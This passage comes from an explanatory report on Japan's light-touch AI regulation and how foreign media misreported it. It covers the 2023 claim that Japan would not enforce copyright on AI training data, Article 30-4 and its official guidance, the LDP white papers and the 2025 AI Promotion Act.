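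The party's count of its white papers is also unclear. In 2026 it wrote that the ideas in "three editions" had become policy, but it didn't name them. Two must be the 2023 and 2024 papers. The third is unlikely to be the 2026 paper, because its proposals were new and could not have become policy yet. The project team also issued emergency proposals in December 2023, but it did not call them a white paper. A 2025 edition would fit the yearly pattern best, though this is only a guess. The title "AI White Paper 2.0" doesn't help identify the third edition, because that paper was at least the party's third on any of these counts.

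## How was Japan's light-touch reputation reported abroad, and how accurate were the reports?

Foreign reports were right on the main point, that Japan has chosen lighter rules for AI than the European Union and that its copyright law is unusually generous to developers. But some writers mistook the ruling party's papers for government policy, and some treated the goal of an AI-friendly Japan as already achieved. Others assumed that because Japan had few rules written for AI, no law applied to AI there. The most widely repeated example of this last mistake is a claim about copyright that spread in June 2023.

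### April 2023: did Japan embrace ChatGPT?

On the day of Altman's visit, Komiya and Sugiyama (2023) of Reuters reported the government spokesman's conditions for using ChatGPT and the digital minister's doubts about it. Their story does not suggest that Japan had decided anything.

The Observer also quoted the spokesman's conditions in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Visits Japan As Its Government Embraces ChatGPT*, but called Japan's welcome "unique among Western countries". The same article gives reasons to doubt this. The United States had not proposed formal AI rules, and Britain planned to rely on existing laws. The governments that wanted restrictions were in continental Europe and Ireland. Ireland was considering a ban like Italy's, and Germany was considering limiting access.

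Some Japanese institutions were wary of ChatGPT. Several universities had barred students from using it for essays and reports, and the education ministry planned to draft guidelines for schools because people feared that heavy use would harm learning. When asked about the Italian ban, the government's spokesman said only that Japan was aware of what other countries were doing. Foreign reporters could fairly have written that Japan was friendlier to OpenAI than Italy was.

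### June 2023: "copyright doesn't apply to AI training"

On 2 June 2023, Rosenthol (2023), writing from an Adobe address, sent a news item to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C. According to the item, Japan's government had "reaffirmed that it will not enforce copyrights on data used in AI training", even for material from illegal sites. The message linked to the website of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. BIIA republished the full text and credited it to a site called Technomancers.ai.

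The article links to only one source, a post in the politicians' section of go2senkyo, a Japanese election site. The story therefore seems to rest on one politician's account of what Keiko Nagaoka, the minister responsible for education and culture, had said. Nagaoka was speaking in the House of Representatives, according to *Training Data Free-For-All*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, but the article placed the remarks at a "local meeting". By July the business site Verdict was calling it a "local council meeting". The original article also gave no source for its claim that AI could raise Japan's GDP by 50 percent or more in a short time.

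The claim became firmer as it spread. *AI Art Wars* (2023), published on 5 June by IFACCA, an international federation of arts councils, stated that Japan "has declared" that training does not violate copyright and called this a "decision", although nobody had made a new decision. Carlo (2023), a correspondent on the W3C list, pointed out within seventy minutes of Rosenthol's message that, as far as he knew, the law was unchanged and still protected copyright owners against unreasonable harm. This correction spread much less widely. More than two years later, *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) still described Japan as "reportedly" permitting training on content from illegal sites, and its education minister as indicating that AI companies could use "whatever they want".

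#### What Article 30-4 permits

The law in question, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, lets anyone use a copyrighted work, as far as necessary, when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work or to let someone else enjoy them. One of its examples is data analysis, which means extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing elements of a large number of works. A developer who copies a thousand novels so that a model can learn statistical patterns normally doesn't need permission, because the purpose isn't to enjoy the novels, as it would be for someone who copied them to read.

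Article 30-4 does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of its use.

Japan's copyright rules on data analysis were not new in 2023. Japan introduced the world's first copyright exception for data analysis in 2009 and broadened it in 2018, according to *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* by Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University. Ueno considers the exception more robust than those in other jurisdictions. It covers commercial users, doesn't let copyright owners opt out, and doesn't require developers to have obtained the works lawfully.

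That last point makes the "illegal sites" part of the viral story hard to dismiss. DeepLearning.AI contradicted that account of Nagaoka's remarks, reporting that Nagaoka said the law technically prohibited the use of illegally obtained works but was difficult to enforce. Ueno is the better authority on the statute itself, and Stephens (2024), in *Japan’s Text and Data Mining (TDM) Copyright Exception for AI Training*, agrees that it has no explicit ban on pirated material, although Stephens regrets this.

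#### The Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance

The dispute over generative AI led the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers copyright, to ask an expert subcommittee how the existing law applied. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, the aim was to address people's concerns without waiting for court precedents to accumulate. The subcommittee met seven times from July 2023 and received 24,938 public comments. It published its "General Understanding", which is not legally binding, on 15 March 2024.

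Much of it concerns the word "enjoyment". Article 30-4 does not apply if a developer's purposes include both analysis and enjoyment. This could happen when someone trains an existing model further on particular works, intending it to reproduce their original expression. If the finished model produces such material remarkably often, that can count as evidence of that intent. The word "remarkably" was added after Ueno objected that an earlier draft might force companies to take preventive measures to keep the exception.

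Article 30-4 may also not cover collecting works for retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up documents and uses them to write an answer. Copyright Agency's *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright* (2024) takes this example from the official English overview. Ueno explains, however, that Article 47-5 may still allow small, incidental extracts.

The guidance also explains what could count as unreasonable harm. The clearest case is a developer copying, without paying, a database that a publisher sells for data analysis, which damages the market for that database. Bypassing technical barriers to collect the same material from the publisher's website may also damage that market. Imitating an artist's style is more contentious. The subcommittee stated the conventional view that a flood of images in someone's style does not cause unreasonable harm if they share only ideas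 with the originals, but it recorded that a number of members disagreed.

A lawfully trained model can still produce unlawful output. An AI-generated picture can infringe copyright if it shares the original expression of an existing work and depends on that work, and the guidance generally presumes dependence when the model trained on the work. Stephens quotes a draft under which developers who knowingly collect material from pirate sites are more likely to be liable for infringement.

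Stephens rightly calls the idea of a blanket exception "miles off-base", but goes too far in concluding that Japan has defined its exception narrowly. Neither Stephens nor Ueno is a neutral observer. Stephens is a former Time Warner executive who writes in defence of copyright, and Ueno has promoted Japan for years as a "paradise for machine learning". Still, the features Ueno lists are in the law, and they make it broad by international standards. The viral headline was roughly right about ordinary training, but the story wrongly presented the rule as new and as a refusal to enforce copyright, and it left out the limits.

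### July 2023: softer rules than Europe's

A month later, Reuters published a better-founded report, which The Japan Times (2023) ran on 4 July. An unnamed official close to the deliberations said Japan was leaning towards softer AI rules than the EU's. Japan aimed to work out an approach by the end of the year, and it would probably be closer to the American one. The official did not explain where Japan's rules would differ.

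One anonymous official is weak evidence of a country's policy, but Reuters also quoted Yutaka Matsuo, the chair of the government's AI Strategy Council. He called the EU's rules "a little too strict" and thought it almost impossible to specify the copyrighted material used in deep learning, according to a longer version of the report, iTnews Asia's *Japan leaning toward softer AI rules than EU*. The report disclosed that Matsuo was also an independent director of the technology investor SoftBank Group.

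The forecast was right about how Japan would compare with Europe but too optimistic about the timetable. Japan spent much of 2024 considering binding rules for the most powerful models, and settled on a law without penalties only in 2025. It is harder to judge whether its approach was "closer to the US", because the US issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 and repealed it in January 2025.

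Some headlines went further than the official had. *Japan becomes latest country proposing hands-off AI regulation* (2023), a press item that New York University's Stern business school lists under Paul Barrett's name, replaced "softer" with "hands-off". But its headline also described businesses as "likely to follow EU rules", which would make Japan's choice matter less for companies that sell in Europe.

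### October 2024: a party paper becomes a government paper

Writing in The Diplomat, the academics Adam Bartley, Aiden Warren and Charles T. Hunt mistook the LDP's 2024 paper for a government one. But they correctly presented the AI-friendly slogan as a goal, and noted that Japan's copyright rules helped attract AI companies.

The mistake about who wrote the paper led to a more serious one. The article said that Tokyo had "adopted a minimalist hard law approach" in the Diet, but the Diet had no AI bill before it in October 2024. The party had only asked for a minimal legal framework, and a government study group was still considering whether Japan needed one. A company reading the article could have prepared for legal duties that the government never adopted.

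They also contrasted a 2023 paper focused on the regulatory framework with an "overwhelmingly growth-oriented" paper in 2024. This contrast is misleading, because most of the 2023 recommendations were about promoting AI and the 2024 paper was firmer about binding law.

### February 2025: Habuka's account of the change of course

The most useful foreign account of Japanese policy is *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, which Hiroki Habuka wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank, in February 2025. Habuka is a former deputy director for global digital governance at Japan's economy ministry, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025).

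According to Habuka, Japan was heading towards new regulation in early 2024 but then reversed course. An LDP concept paper from February 2024 and a Cabinet Office paper from May are evidence of the move towards regulation. The government study group's interim report of February 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, which supports the claim of a reversal.

Habuka's account fits the documents well and distinguishes the party from the government, but it needs two small corrections. Habuka writes that both papers of early 2024 "recommended" new regulation of large models, but the Cabinet Office's paper was more tentative. The story also started earlier, with the party's 2023 paper.

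Habuka gives several reasons for the retreat. AI risks are complex, and nobody could yet assess the safety of advanced models well. The LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious legislation difficult. The United States was also loosening its rules under President Trump, who revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

The American repeal is probably the weakest of these explanations. Habuka writes that the study group released its draft for public comment before the Chinese model DeepSeek drew wide attention in January 2025, and that the draft already rejected rules aimed only at large models. The repeal came on 20 January, so the draft was probably finished by then. Trump's election the previous November could still have influenced the draft.

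Habuka broadly supported the light-touch approach, arguing that AI mostly amplifies existing risks, but criticized how the government had reached it. The study group's discussions were closed, and Habuka wanted a more open process with people from a wider range of fields. Habuka also worried that companies that gave the government information would attract criticism, while those that refused would escape it.

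### Was Japan already AI-friendly?

Some lawyers were calling Japan AI-friendly before the LDP adopted its slogan. Around early March 2024, the legal blog Privacy World wrote that the revised Copyright Act had made Japan "one of the world's most AI-friendly countries". That is defensible as a judgement about copyright, but it would be much harder to defend as a claim about how much people in Japan used AI or how much companies invested in it.

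To support its 2025 AI bill, the government argued that Japan needed a law to promote AI, citing figures that suggest the country did not already lead the world. According to the Cabinet Office, only 9 percent of individuals in Japan had used generative AI. Japan ranked 12th in the world for private investment in AI, a figure that Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* attributes to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024.

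The Diplomat, by contrast, reported that Japanese brands were "leading the world in AI deployment", with 82 percent of businesses using AI fully, partially or in pilots, compared with 61 percent in the United States. These figures don't strictly contradict the government's, because a company running one small trial can count as a user. For the same reason, they are poor evidence of world leadership, and other figures for companies suggest that Japan is not leading.

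In January 2026 the Taipei Times published a commentary by Mickey Mikitani, the founder and chief executive of the internet group Rakuten, who strongly supports Japan's approach. He praised the country's "innovation-first" policy but acknowledged that only half of Japanese firms used generative AI, compared with more than 90 percent in the United States, China and Germany.

Mikitani has a direct business interest in the subject. Rakuten develops language models for Japanese and works with American AI companies, and in the commentary he asks for faster approval of data centres and warns against "digital sovereignty". He summarises the AI Promotion Act accurately, since it has no penalties that could deter companies from using AI. He correctly treats "most AI-friendly country" as a goal, but attributes it only to "a 2024 white paper", without mentioning that a party wrote it. Because this comes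 straight after a sentence about the Act, readers could easily take it for a government paper.

Mikitani is less reliable on copyright, crediting "Japanese courts" with interpreting the law to allow AI training. The permission is in the statute, and the Agency for Cultural Affairs issued its guidance because there were few court decisions to rely on.

The commentary also cites an Ipsos survey in which a quarter of Japanese respondents felt anxious about AI's effect on their lives, the lowest share in 32 countries. Low anxiety isn't evidence that the public wanted a light touch, because someone can be fairly relaxed about AI and still want rules for it. According to another of the government's figures from 2025, 77 percent of people thought AI needed regulation.

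Japanese ministers were more careful than some of their admirers. In July 2025 Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, prepared slides for the foreign press with a subtitle that described Japan as "aiming" to become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The first slide after the title listed AI's benefits alongside its risks, including more sophisticated crime, leaks of confidential information, copyright infringement and effects on jobs.

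### Few AI rules, but plenty of law

Existing laws apply to AI companies in Japan, as Habuka's reports show, though "light touch" can suggest that these companies are free to do as they like. When DeepSeek became popular, Japan placed no specific restrictions on private companies that used it, but laws on disinformation and the misuse of data still applied. In CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (October 2025), Habuka described a policy of promoting AI while applying existing laws to specific risks and updating them where necessary, a more accurate summary of Japan's approach than "hands-off". Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers, similarly explains that Japanese authorities have issued frameworks within the existing legal system rather than building a separate one for AI.

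Sekiguchi (2026) reported in June, in *Japan's AI copyright bargain*, that the government's new intellectual property strategy kept AI training largely protected but made it harder for companies to be secretive. The strategy included transparency rules, controls on web crawling, and talks about paying creators.

The transparency rules are soft law, so developers are not legally required to follow them. At a meeting on 18 August, an official presenting revisions to the draft code on generative AI and intellectual property called it soft law when comparing it with the EU's AI Act, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026). The government has since adopted the code, which urges AI companies to disclose their training data, as the games site Automaton reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*. Three years earlier, Matsuo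 had objected to a similar disclosure requirement in the EU as nearly impossible to meet.

An amendment to the election law, outlined by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, will, however, create a binding duty aimed specifically at AI. From 1 March 2027, anyone who distributes election material online containing images or video that AI has made or altered must label it. The duty does not cover trivial edits, or drawings and animations that nobody would mistake for real footage. Large online platforms will also have to take steps against the spread of information that could undermine fair elections.
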